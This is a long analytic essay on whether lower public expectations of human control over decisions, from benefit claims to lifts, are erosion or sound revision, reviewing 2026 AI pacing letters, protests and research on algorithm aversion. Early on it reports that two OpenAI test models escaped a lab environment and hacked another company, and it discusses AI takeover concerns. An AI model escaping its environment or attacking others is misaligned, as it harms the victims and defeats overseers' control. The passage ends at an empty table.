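In 2026 the most prominent objections concerned AI that might become too capable. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) is a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, who feared that capabilities might accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stresses that they asked for preparation, not an immediate slowdown. Signatories disagreed with each other. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but signed because a plan was better than a panicked response to a crisis.

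The letter bases its case on the automation of AI research and on competitive pressure. It appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed that two of its test models had escaped a lab environment and hacked another company, according to Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The timing makes the letter look like an alarmed response to the incident, but the letter does not mention it.

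The request was also weaker than the 2023 call for a six-month pause, to which ACS's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* compares it. The difference may not be a sign of an eroded goal, because the 2026 request came from a different group, people who worked for the companies that a slowdown would restrain. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved towards more restraint over the same period. According to Inc. Russia, he criticised the 2023 letter for missing technical nuance, but in July 2026 he said that AI development might have to slow so that society could prepare.

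By late November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had announced that the company was delaying the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. It would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build its successors. According to Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving*, the 14-day wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei himself recommended, which Reuters sees as a sign of the pressure on AI companies to keep up. Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen the wait over time.

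OpenAI's leaders objected to the loss of control itself. Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* reports that Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, strongly disagreed with a gradual handover to AI. In a company post on 30 November, they argued that even a perfectly aligned system could slip beyond human control, and proposed limits on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. The claim that people object only to errors is therefore wrong for at least these two people. But they were defending humanity's control over its future, and someone could hold that view and still let software decide every benefit claim.

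The proposed limits can also rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow, according to Altman, as quoted in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Raising them could be sound if that confidence comes from evidence, but if it comes from a few years without an accident, the limits could drift much like a floating goal.

Outsiders find it hard to check what the companies do. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* argues that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date, and that the company alone decides when it has done enough. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, assess its models and safety practices. This partly addresses the problem, but assessing a model does not enforce a delay.

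Others want much more. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, which Amodei considers neither feasible nor desirable. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI. There is also opposition from China, which has called pacing a "Cold War tactic", according to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. This is much the kind of mobilisation and counter-mobilisation that Jedlička expected.

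Street protest has stayed small. In San Francisco, nearly 200 people marched in March and about 400 in July, according to Financial Express' *'Stop AI Race'* (2026). In November, about 150 gathered outside OpenAI's offices (Zougla's *Σαν Φρανσίσκο* (2026)). The organisers had announced rallies in about 20 cities, so total turnout may have been larger than in July. In London, more than 300 marched in February and hundreds in November. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* quotes marchers who feared human extinction and a loss of control. The San Francisco marchers in July also complained about job cuts, rising rents and environmental harm, so marches against AI are not always about human control.

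The calls lasted at least four months after the July incident and led to some costly action, so they were more than a passing alarm. It is less clear that they reflect a settled standard, because new incidents kept renewing the concern. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September for safety and security work, and there has not been a year without new incidents to show whether the demands would last. The most effective defenders of a standard are also AI developers, who can see the systems up close. Wider public wariness, such as the fall in acceptance that the Swiss survey found after 2022, has not yet drawn more than a few hundred people to any of these marches.

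## The argument that lower expectations can be a sound revision

The marches could be small because most people have got used to AI, or because they have considered what AI does for them and see no great loss. The ratchet argument and Jedlička's reply differ on whether people will resist, but on both views a lower expectation of human control is a cause for worry. The argument for revision is that people can be right to expect less human control.

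### Goals that ought to fall

Writers on eroding goals accept that a goal should be lowered if it was wrong to begin with. The Systems Thinker adds that extenuating circumstances can also justify lowering one. A typical bad reason for lowering a goal is that the organisation will return to the old standard once things settle down.

In an invented example, a department receives 10,000 benefit claims, of which 9,000 are simple and 1,000 complicated. Officers get 5 per cent of the simple claims wrong and 10 per cent of the complicated ones. Software gets 1 per cent of the simple claims wrong and 25 per cent of the complicated ones.

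| Who decides | Errors on simple claims | Errors on complicated claims | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers decide everything | 450 | 100 | 550 |
| Software decides everything | 90 | 250 | 340 |
| Software decides simple claims, officers the rest | 90 | 100 | 190 |

Someone who learned these figures and cared mainly about errors would have good reason to accept a fall in the officers' share from 100 per cent to 10 per cent, and to stop there, because handing over the last tenth would add 150 errors. In the floating-goal model, by contrast, the goal follows performance down with no built-in stopping point. So one sign of a sound revision is that the people making it can say how far it should go and what evidence would change their minds.

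### How well people decide

The argument depends on how well people make decisions, and their record is mixed. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' judgments with statistical rules, mostly in medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. The experts did substantially better in only 6 to 16 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, though in many others they did about as well as the rules.

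People are also inconsistent. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein describe an insurance company that gave the same cases to several of its underwriters. Two underwriters' prices for the same case typically differed by 55 per cent, while the company's executives had expected about 10 per cent.

In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied judges in New York City who decided whether to release defendants before trial. They estimated that using a model could have cut crime by up to 25 per cent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 42 per cent without increasing crime. These figures come from a simulation. The researchers had to infer what jailed defendants would have done if released, based on differences in how strict the judges were.

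Consistency also has a drawback, because software repeats a mistake for everyone in the same position, while a claimant wrongly refused by one officer may do better with another. Software that learns from past decisions can also reproduce the prejudices of the people who made them. The evidence supports handing particular decisions to software after comparing it with human officers, but it does not show that software is generally better.

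### No neutral starting point

Any claim that human control has declined depends on the date chosen as the baseline. Where human control was high in the past, particular people held it, often over others who had no say. In the 1930s, British officials settled claims by hand under the household means test, which could cut an unemployed person's benefit because an adult child at home had found work. Until 1974, American federal law let lenders refuse a woman credit because of her sex. A baseline set in those years would include a high level of human control, but also arrangements that few people would want back.

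Ecologists have a similar dispute about which state of nature to restore. Many North American projects have aimed for the landscape that existed before Europeans arrived in 1492. But Indigenous peoples had already shaped that landscape, partly by burning it, and most of the continent's largest mammals had died out thousands of years earlier. In 2005 a group led by the ecologist Josh Donlan proposed a much older baseline, with elephants and cheetahs brought in to stand in for the extinct species. Geologists disagree about the start date of the Anthropocene, the proposed age of dominant human influence on the Earth. In 2024 a panel rejected a proposal to start it in 1952.

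Some ecologists, including Richard Hobbs, argue that many places have changed too much to restore. They call these places novel ecosystems and want people to value them for what they now do. In Puerto Rico, for instance, an introduced African tree colonised abandoned farmland, and native trees have since grown up beneath it. Carolina Murcia and other critics replied in 2014 that nobody had shown when an ecosystem becomes impossible to restore, and that the concept of novel ecosystems could weaken the case for restoration.

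The critics' worry also applies to human control. A department that has dismissed its officers can truthfully say that the old system can't be restored, but only because it dismissed them. Some baselines are still better than others, even without a neutral date to choose. People can compare two arrangements by how well each served those who lived under it, whether or not either one is natural.

### Benefits, control and the identity of the decider

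If people revise their expectations for good reasons, they should care more about what a decider delivers than about whether it is human. Schaap's team at Radboud University in the Netherlands tested this in three experiments with nearly 400 British adults each, which AIhub's *Benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision-making* (2023) summarises. Participants imagined that an expert or an algorithm was choosing investments for them or, in the third experiment, a partner for a date. The researchers randomly varied three features:

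- whether the decider was a human expert or an algorithm
- whether the expected benefit was high or low (a return of 20 or 2 per cent, or a match of 92 or 57 per cent)
- whether the participant could overrule the decision

Participants then rated how far they accepted the decision, from 1 to 7. The table shows the average ratings.

| Experiment | Low benefit → high benefit | No say → final say | Algorithm → human expert |
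|---|---|---|---|
| Investing | 4.68 → 5.32 | 4.58 → 5.41 | No significant difference |
| Investing, repeated | 4.44 → 4.93 | 4.32 → 5.04 | No significant difference |
| Dating | 3.82 → 4.96 | 3.93 → 4.87 | 4.20 → 4.58 |

Benefits and the final say raised acceptance every time. Having a human expert reliably raised it only in dating, where the effect was a third as large as that of a better match.

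In these experiments, "control" meant the participant's own power to say no, not whether a human made the decision. Participants accepted a human expert investing their money without asking less readily than an arrangement that left them the final say. A benefit claimant has no final say, whether or not a human decides the claim.

One result suggests that people without a say may care more about whether an expert or an algorithm decides. In the repeated investing experiment, they were more willing to use an expert (5.07) than an algorithm (4.29), while participants with a final say rated the two about equally. But the researchers tested 18 such interactions and only this one was significant, which is about what chance alone would produce.

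In three 2025 experiments with about 210 participants each, Schaap and colleagues asked people to choose between an expert and an algorithm. When participants had a real £1 to invest, they favoured whichever promised the higher return, and whether they had the final say made no significant difference. In an imagined dating service, having the final say mattered more to people than the accuracy of the match, and they leaned slightly towards the human.

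These results support the revision view, since acceptance followed the benefits, but they are weaker evidence about welfare claims. The promised returns on £1 differed by 18 pence, and people might be less willing to give up their say if their rent depended on the decision. The researchers also told participants how well each decider would perform, which claimants rarely know. And people who readily give up their say for a gain might do so repeatedly, as the ratchet argument predicts. Schaap asked in the AIhub article how much autonomy people would give up if others told them that leaving decisions to computers was much easier.

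### The driverless lift

The replacement of lift operators shows that the public can come to a settled acceptance of reduced human control. Push-button lifts appeared in private houses and small apartment buildings from the 1890s, according to Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*. Henn (2015), in *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, reports that people would step into a driverless lift, find no operator and walk straight out again. The public took more than 50 years to become comfortable with driverless lifts. Distrust may not explain all of the delay, because a system that suits a small apartment building may not cope with the traffic in an office tower.

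New York's lift operators went on strike in September 1945. Thousands of workers were still idle on the fifth day, when both sides accepted arbitration (Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945)). Henn says the strike kept one and a half million office workers from their jobs, and that building owners then demanded a change. Manufacturers ran advertisements in which children pressed the buttons and grandmothers rode safely. They also fitted lifts with a red stop button, a telephone and a recorded voice that gave instructions.

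Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* describes a talking lift that Westinghouse introduced in a New York office building in 1954. Owners of new buildings often kept operators in automatic lifts until they believed tenants would press the buttons themselves. Tenants could therefore get used to the automatic lift while an operator was still there.

The change had drawbacks. The number of operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963, according to their union's president, cited in Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963), a retelling of news from that year. Some young women waited for a crowd rather than board an empty car, although no police figures showed a rise in crime. Ten years earlier, a Chicago union leader had warned that operators prevented robberies and assaults and that rents would not fall when they left, according to a clipping on the website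 Pessimists Archive. The Empire State Building's managers expected to recover the $2 million cost of automatic lifts within five years by dismissing 65 operators.

Time's *What History Says About the Risk of AI Automating Jobs Away* cites research by James Bessen of Boston University on the 271 occupations in the 1950 US census. Lift operator was the only one that had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation.

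In return for giving up operators, people got lifts they could use without an attendant, even during a strike. Not all of the improvement came from removing operators. According to a timeline in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, devices that keep a lift from moving while its doors are open date from the 1920s, when operators were still common. The older service also had not treated everyone alike. A photograph on Google Arts & Culture shows a sign for a "colored" lift, and according to its caption, Black people could never ride in the lifts for white people.

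The lift is a favourable example for the revision view. Passengers began choosing the floor themselves and gained a button to stop the machine, so they had more control than before. A lift also makes no judgments about people, unlike software that assesses benefit claims.

### Sour grapes

Almost nobody now misses lift operators, but that alone does not show the change was good, because people can stop wanting what they cannot have. In Aesop's fable, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in 1983 to explain adaptive preferences, which people form by fitting their desires to their options. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that, for Elster, this happens unconsciously, in reaction to the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. Anyone who judged the fox's situation only by its wants would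 conclude it had lost nothing.

The economist Amartya Sen worried about deprived people who had learned to want little. He often cited a 1944 health survey near Calcutta in which nearly half of the widowers but only about one widow in forty described their health as poor or indifferent, although the widows were probably no healthier. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She has described malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who showed no anger about their lack of clean water until they learned from a government programme that they could demand it.

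Adapting one's preferences to what is possible can be reasonable. Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, observes that few commentators wholly dismiss adaptive preferences. Someone who at 50 gives up hope of becoming a concert pianist may be happier and just as rational. But it is hard to tell sensible adjustment from sour grapes without favouring the preferences one agrees with.

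One criterion that follows from this literature is knowledge of the alternative, which the women in Andhra Pradesh gained only when the programme reached them. Another is a real option to return. Elster reasoned that if people are free to do something or not to do it, necessity cannot have shaped their wish. The option of having an officer decide after a ten-week wait would barely be real for someone who needs the money this month.

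The remaining criterion is that people endorse how their expectation changed, meaning they would keep the new one after learning how they acquired it. Elster contrasted the fox with people who deliberately reshape their own desires. Someone who learned that a company had hidden the old option to make them forget it would probably not endorse the process.

The table applies the criteria to the lift and to two uses of AI. In one, a saver moves from a financial adviser to an app that picks investments. In the other, a claimant asks for a Universal Credit advance, and the department's model determines whether the request gets extra scrutiny.

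| Criterion | Lift passenger in the 1950s | Saver using an app | Claimant asking for an advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the alternative | Yes, from riding with operators | Yes, from using an adviser | Probably not, since even the employee who decides is not told of the model's part |
| Can return | Yes, while some lifts kept operators | Yes, while advisers take small accounts | No, since only the department pays advances |
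| Endorses how the change came about | Probably, since riders could judge the result themselves | Yes, by choosing it | Unknown, since the department made the choice |

The saver's lower expectation of human control is therefore a revision, even if the app later performs badly. The claimant's silence is not evidence of acceptance. The model may still be justified, but the department would have to show this with evidence about the model's errors rather than by pointing to a lack of complaints.

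The criteria describe only how people came to accept a change, so a person could meet all three and still give up something that Nussbaum thinks everybody needs. They also apply to one person at a time. If enough savers move to apps, advisers may stop taking small accounts, and savers who wanted an adviser will lose that option without having chosen to. Their children will then have only the app, much as today's lift passengers have only ever had lifts without operators.

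## Whether contact with algorithmic decisions makes people accept them

Savers whose parents had financial advisers may grow up with only an investment app. The ratchet argument holds only if long contact with the app would make them accept it however badly it invests. Experiments can partly test this, though most last minutes and the argument concerns decades.

### Four meanings of familiarity

Researchers use the word "familiarity" for at least four kinds of contact with a system:

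- hearing that it exists, as when a newspaper reports that the Department for Work and Pensions uses a model to pick claims for review
- using it, as when a claimant asks a chatbot to explain a letter about a benefit
- being subject to it, as when software refuses the claim
- knowing how well it works, as when the claimant reads that a tool matches 87 per cent of illnesses correctly

A person can have one kind of contact without the others. Someone who asks for a Universal Credit advance is subject to a model they have probably never heard of, and someone who uses a chatbot every day may have no idea how often it is wrong. The ratchet argument is mainly about people who are subject to algorithmic decisions, but most of the research is about people who use AI or have heard of it.

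Acceptance has several meanings too. Everett, Claessens and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour. Roughly, these are whether a system deserves trust, whether a person feels it, and whether the person acts on it. A claimant who goes along with a decision because there is no alternative shows at most trusting behaviour.

### Reasons to expect trust or contempt

In the mere-exposure effect, associated with the psychologist Robert Zajonc, people gradually come to prefer a word, a food or a song because they have met it before, even if they learn nothing about its merits. This mechanism would suit the ratchet argument best, because acceptance would grow whether or not the decisions were good. But the effect may not carry over from songs to algorithmic decisions, because a decision such as a refused claim can leave someone unable to pay the rent.

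People may also come to trust AI by learning about it. According to *Developing trustworthy artificial intelligence*, a review of research on trust, familiarity gives people a framework for understanding AI, lets them form concrete expectations of it and lowers the risk they perceive. Such contact removes a fear of the unknown, so it should increase trust only if the system turns out to be better than people feared.

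Contact can also put people off, because they may see the software make mistakes or know the task well enough to think they would do it better. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) reports that aversion to algorithms is often stronger among experts in the field. If that holds for benefits, officers would be warier of the software than claimants, and an office that dismissed its officers would also lose many of the software's best-informed critics. Ignorance may even help acceptance at first, since MSI's *Who's Most Receptive to AI?* suggests that the people who know least about AI may accept it most readily because it seems like magic to them.

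### Hearing that computers do the job

In *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?* (2018), Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues asked online participants who should make each of 18 decisions, such as sentencing a criminal or choosing which advertisements to show. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely computers" to "definitely humans". Two of the three surveys also asked how much participants had heard about, or had experience with, computers making that type of decision, so the answers don't separate hearing about a system from using one.

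In one of these surveys, of 98 people, those more familiar with computers in a given role preferred computers for it in 16 of the 18 scenarios. In the other, of 100 people, the link was significant in only 7. True correlations of about 0.2 could produce both results. In samples of this size, a correlation has to be about 0.2 to count as significant, so each would reach significance about half the time. Because the same people judged every scenario, the results would also tend to rise and fall together, so the number of significant results could differ widely between surveys. A correlation of 0.2 is weak, and would mean that familiarity accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in preferences. Even so, only familiarity and people's views of how good computers and humans are at complicated tasks predicted preferences consistently. Age and personality did not help.

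To test whether exposure causes the preference, Kramer and colleagues chose a decision that few participants knew about. In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors, and each round requires a decision about which patients take part. In two runs with 177 people in total, participants gave their preferences, read a short article about kidney exchanges, and gave their preferences again. Every article said that either computers or humans could direct an exchange. Depending on the version, it also said that computers already did so in some places, that computers were believed to achieve higher success rates, both, or neither.

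On average, participants moved 0.49 points towards computers on a five-point scale. Readers of the article with neither sentence also shifted significantly, which looks like an effect of mere exposure. Readers of the article with both sentences shifted more, but readers of the articles with only one shifted less than readers of the article with neither. Each version had about 44 readers, so this ordering may be chance. Nobody read an unrelated article for comparison, so part of the shift may come from asking people the same question twice, the second time just after they had read about the subject. Views on the other decisions moved by 0.2 points or less, which suggests that the articles had some effect of their own.

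In a further experiment, Kramer and colleagues gave 154 people the plainest article, then asked them to imagine a trusted authority saying that computers already coordinated kidney exchanges. Participants who heard only this moved 0.78 points towards computers. Those who also heard that there was not enough data to say whether computers did better than humans moved 0.29 points towards humans.

Mere exposure cannot explain the difference, because both groups heard about the same use of computers. Kramer and colleagues suggest that people take deployment as a sign that a system works. This is sensible if organisations test what they deploy. Otherwise, a department could introduce software, the public could infer that it must be good, and the department could cite the lack of complaints as a reason to go further, without anyone having checked the software.

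Kramer and colleagues also told some participants that humans could override the computer and others that they could not, but this made no difference in any of the three surveys. In the investing and dating experiments by Schaap's team, participants were more accepting when they had the final say themselves. People may value their own veto much more than a stranger's. If so, promising that an officer can step in would do little to reassure them.

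### Using AI, and letting someone else drive

*Adopting AI* (Horowitz and co-authors, 2023) uses surveys of 1,000 American adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020. Respondents rated their support for self-driving cars, surgery without a surgeon, automated cyber defence and autonomous weapons. The 2020 respondents also received a score from 0 to 5 for how much they used AI and knew about it. Compared with a low score, a high score was associated with 9 per cent more support for the cars, 10 per cent more for the surgery and 6 per cent more for cyber defence. Support for autonomous weapons did not differ significantly.

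Using AI accounted for these results much more than knowing about it did. People who used AI at home or work, or let it choose their films and music, tended to be more supportive. People who correctly answered questions about what counts as AI were not more supportive, though the researchers suspect the questions were too hard.

A one-time survey cannot show that using AI caused support for it, because people who like AI are also more likely to use it. *Familiarity breeds trust in AI*, a 2025 poll of five countries by the public relations firm Edelman, calls hands-on experience "the fastest route to trust". It also says that people who trust AI embrace it faster, so the link could run in either direction.

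Horowitz and co-authors also expected people to accept a machine more easily for a task they already left to someone else. They compared support for self-driving cars between people who had used ride-hailing apps before the pandemic and people who had not.

| Use of ride-hailing apps | Respondents | Support self-driving cars | Would ride in one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 564 | 42% | 32% |
| A few times a year | 234 | 63% | 50% |
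| A few times a month | 89 | 67% | 58% |
| A few times a week | 33 | 64% | 64% |
| Almost every day or more | 13 | 62% | 85% |

Support was almost 20 per cent higher among people who had used the apps, even after the researchers controlled for age, education, politics and prior experience of AI. But support rises only between people who never used them and people who rarely did, then stays flat. If each ride made people a little more comfortable, support should keep rising with use. The pattern fits better with a difference between people who are open to such services and people who are not. Willingness to ride does keep rising with use, though the highest figure is based on 13 people.

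The apps matter to the ratchet argument because they suggest that people accept software more readily once they have let a human stranger decide for them. They have less to give up when software replaces the stranger, and benefit claimants have always been in that position. The other comparisons do not support this idea. Respondents without a driving licence, who must let others drive, scored 2.52 on the four-point support scale against 2.37 for drivers, a difference that could be chance. Support was no higher for surgery, which everyone leaves to someone else, than for self-driving cars.

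According to the paper's subtitle, familiarity breeds contempt as well as trust, but the evidence for contempt is weaker. It is mostly that people supported the civilian technologies in general more than they wanted to use them personally. That could be ordinary caution about one's own safety. The same pattern would fit someone who approves of automated benefit decisions as a policy but asks for an officer to handle their own claim.

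Use of a related technology can also be associated with use of AI without leading to trust in it. *Influencing public acceptance of artificial intelligence (AI) in healthcare delivery*, a health survey, found that people who used telehealth services were more likely to use AI for health questions. Yet 92.3 per cent of respondents said they would trust a physician's diagnosis of a serious illness, while only 14.6 per cent would trust ChatGPT's.

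### Eight minutes under an algorithm

None of this research randomly varied whether people were subject to an algorithm, but Raviv and Margalit did so in a field experiment on an online labour market. Their preregistered plan, *The Evolving Politics of using AI-based Algorithms in Public Policy* (2023), set out rival predictions. Personal experience of an algorithm might raise support for using algorithms in public policy regardless of its quality, as the ratchet argument implies, or the effect might depend on whether the experience was good or bad.

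In February 2023 researchers surveyed American workers and offered them further work. One task paid $1, and the other paid $3 and was advertised as suited to people who could see the bigger picture. Three days later each worker learned whether they had got the better task, and whether an algorithm or a named member of staff had made the choice. In fact the researchers had assigned both the task and the stated decision-maker at random, and both tasks were the same eight minutes of reading expert comments and rating their tone. Four to seven days later, an apparently unrelated employer asked the workers whether algorithms should replace people in eight public decisions, including parole, police patrols, visas and food stamps. About 1,500 workers finished all three stages.

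Workers who got their task from the algorithm were less satisfied with the assignment, put in less effort and classified the comments slightly less accurately, though the difference in accuracy was only marginally significant. Their support for algorithms in public policy did not change. The estimated effect ranged from 0.001 to 0.010 on the researchers' scale, depending on the calculation, and no estimate differed significantly from zero. Getting the worse task from the algorithm did not change support either. Most workers had noticed who chose their task, so inattention does not explain the result.

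Information did change opinion. Some workers rated mostly favourable comments about AI, some rated mostly unfavourable ones, and the rest read about fashion. Favourable comments raised support by 0.043 to 0.045 on the same scale, measured days later. Readers of favourable comments were 12 percentage points more likely than people who had read nothing about AI to support using it to decide where to step up enforcement against illegal building, and readers of unfavourable comments were 8 points less likely. Opinion also shifted significantly on food stamps, the closest of the eight decisions to a British benefit claim, but hardly changed on parole and restraining orders.

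Favourable comments increased support among both sceptical and supportive workers, while unfavourable ones reduced it among supporters but had little effect on sceptics. When asked which comment had persuaded them most, 26 per cent of those who read favourable comments chose one about AI's accuracy and 21 per cent chose one about safety at work. Those who read unfavourable comments most often chose ones about racial discrimination and the use of aggregate data to judge individuals. These reasons concern the quality of the decisions, as the revision view would predict.

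The finding that being subject to an algorithm has no effect is uncertain. The estimates are consistent with an effect of up to about 0.03, roughly two-thirds of the effect of favourable comments. Eight minutes of work with $2 at stake also cannot reproduce years of living under a system. The workers received only one decision, so they could not get used to the algorithm or discover a pattern in its mistakes. They could also walk away, which a claimant cannot afford to do.

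People may also fail to connect a job on a website with the question of who should grant parole. Political scientists have found that people often keep personal experience separate from their policy views unless journalists or politicians link the two. Being refused a visa or benefit by an algorithm might affect opinions about public decisions more easily, and Raviv and Margalit suggest testing that next. Their own result bears more on the claim that any contact with an algorithm normalises algorithms in general.

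### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Seeing an algorithm make forecasts can make people less willing to rely on it, which works against normalisation. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) called this reaction "algorithm aversion". Their participants watched a statistical model make forecasts, a person make them, both, or neither, and then chose whether the model's or the person's future forecasts would determine their bonus. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the person. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that people want perfect predictions and have little tolerance for an algorithm's mistakes.

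This result fits poorly with both the ratchet argument and the argument for revision, because more contact reduced acceptance even though the evidence favoured the machine. Some loss of confidence could be reasonable in people who had expected near perfection, but it is harder to defend preferring a forecaster they had just watched do worse.

A simple model, again with invented numbers, shows what this reaction would do over a long period. Suppose that a claimant rates a decider from 0 to 100 per cent. After each correct decision the rating moves a small fixed fraction of the way towards 100, and after each mistake it moves *w* times that fraction of the way towards zero. If the decider is right in a share *p* of cases, the rating settles where the rises and falls cancel out, at

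**p / (p + w(1 − p))**

With *w* = 1, the claimant counts successes and mistakes equally, and the rating settles at the true success rate. An averse claimant might count each of the software's mistakes three times (*w* = 3). The table also includes a case in which most mistakes go unnoticed and so count as correct decisions.

| Decider | Actual mistakes | Mistakes noticed | Weight of a mistake | Rating in the long run |
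|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officer | 10% | All | 1 | 90% |
| Software, fair claimant | 5% | All | 1 | 95% |
| Software, averse claimant | 5% | All | 3 | 86% |
| Worse software, averse claimant | 20% | One in five | 3 | 89% |

An averse claimant would still prefer an officer who makes twice as many mistakes as the software, however much more contact they had with it. The software would need an error rate below 3.6 per cent to change their mind. But the last row shows how contact could make people accept bad decisions. Software that is wrong a fifth of the time gets a better rating than the accurate software because people catch so few of its mistakes. Claimants rarely learn whether a refusal was correct and never see other people's files, so the last row describes them better than it describes Dietvorst's participants.

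Professionals who check results themselves do notice mistakes. *Implementing an Artificial Intelligence Decision Support System in Radiology* reports interviews with hospital doctors before and during the introduction of an AI system. Beforehand the doctors were cautiously willing to use it, and one trainee thought it would be almost negligent not to look at the output. Once they had used it, trainees complained of false positives, too much output and poor sensitivity, and their trust fell. The doctors had good reason to object, but interviews about one system cannot show how common this is.

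In a second paper, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Designers can use this finding to reduce aversion to algorithms, but it is worrying for human control because it suggests that people may accept a large loss of control if they keep a little. A right of review that seldom changes a decision might have the same effect.

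### Knowing how well a system works

Mahmud, Islam and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding algorithm appreciation*, measured three kinds of familiarity in one experiment. They asked 327 people to predict the value of the S&P 500, an index of American shares, a month ahead, then showed them an algorithm's forecast and let them revise their own. Just over half also read that the algorithm was more accurate than professional advisers about 80 per cent of the time. Afterwards everyone rated their familiarity with algorithms and with predicting share prices, and their trust in algorithms.

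On average, participants moved 45 per cent of the way from their own forecast to the algorithm's. Those one standard deviation more familiar with algorithms than average were about a quarter of a standard deviation more trusting (coefficient 0.240). Familiarity with the task made no significant difference. Reading about the algorithm's accuracy raised trust (coefficient 0.264) and strengthened the link between familiarity and trust.

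These effects are smaller for behaviour than for trust. Familiarity had no direct link with how far people relied on the forecast, and its indirect link through trust was only 0.08. Familiarity was also self-reported, so, as with ride-hailing, the trust may have come first. The information about accuracy is better evidence of a cause, because the researchers controlled who received it. But the "algorithm" was the average of six experts' guesses, and the success rate was scripted. Participants were responding to a claim about performance, much as Kramer's participants responded to being told that computers were already in use. People can therefore revise their views for the right kind of reason and still be wrong if the software is described too favourably.

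According to MIT Sloan, a meta-analysis by Qin and colleagues combined more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. People preferred AI to humans only where they saw AI as more capable and the task did not call for personal treatment, as in forecasting a product's sales. Coders, not the original participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each study, so the result partly reflects the coders' judgment. The finding suggests that a claimant who believes their circumstances are unusual will want a human officer even after learning that the software makes fewer mistakes overall.

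### Contact that lasts

*Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement* (2026) points out that researchers usually measure trust and reliance straight after a participant has used a system, but it describes a few exceptions. Kahr and colleagues had people make repeated legal decisions with AI advice and found that trust kept changing with the AI's accuracy, the type of explanation and the timing of the AI's errors. In another study, experts came to trust a system over time although they knew it was imperfect, and their trust also depended on consistency and transparency. Neither result suggests that people's liking for a system simply grows with exposure.

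*The Belief Update Gate* (2026) cites research in which changes in trust depended on what users had expected as well as on the raw outcomes. Suppose two claimants each see software get 95 of 100 decisions right. One had expected 99 and is disappointed, while the other had expected 80 and is impressed. The same contact makes the first less accepting and the second more accepting, and both should stop changing once their expectations match the record. Most claimants get little feedback on performance, and the same paper cites evidence that people in this position fall back on rules of thumb that lead them to rely on AI too much or too little.

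Experiments on repeated contact are hard to design because what happens in each case depends on the earlier ones. If a researcher gives the same officer some cases with an algorithm and some without, experience of one kind spills over into the other. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) notes that there is still no unified method for estimating such effects. The paper is also about people who decide with an algorithm's help, while assessing the ratchet argument requires evidence about the people subject to those decisions.

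The clearest sign of a changing norm comes from *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026), which surveyed participants in three waves. The share who thought that using AI at work was "not cheating" rose from 57.1 to 69.4 per cent, then stayed at 69.6 per cent. Calling something cheating is a judgment about what is proper, so this measure is closer to a reference point than a rating of trust is. Participants also came to see AI as more reliable, but their confidence in how it handled data fell from 5.5 to 4.9 between the second and third waves. If they had simply grown used to AI in every respect, both ratings should have risen. The study had no comparison group, so it cannot separate the effect of using AI from that of new workplace rules or the news.

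Two other meta-analyses find that resistance to AI is small and shrinking. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades. On average, people responded 0.21 standard deviations more negatively to AI than to the alternative, so if one person rated each, the AI would get the lower rating about 56 per cent of the time. The gap had almost closed in the most recent years, especially in judgments of competence. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so artificial experiments may exaggerate people's reluctance. Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, also found a small, shrinking reluctance in 287 results from over 119,000 people.

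The ratchet argument predicts this trend, but the trend does not show that contact caused it. Each study asked different people about different systems, and the systems improved over the two decades. Reluctance faded mainly in judgments of competence, which would also happen if people were revising their views for good reasons. The experiments also do not settle what whole populations think, since acceptance among Swiss adults fell after 2022 while the experimental gap was closing.

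### How far each kind of contact moves acceptance

The studies use different scales, so only a rough comparison is possible.

| Kind of contact | Best evidence | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
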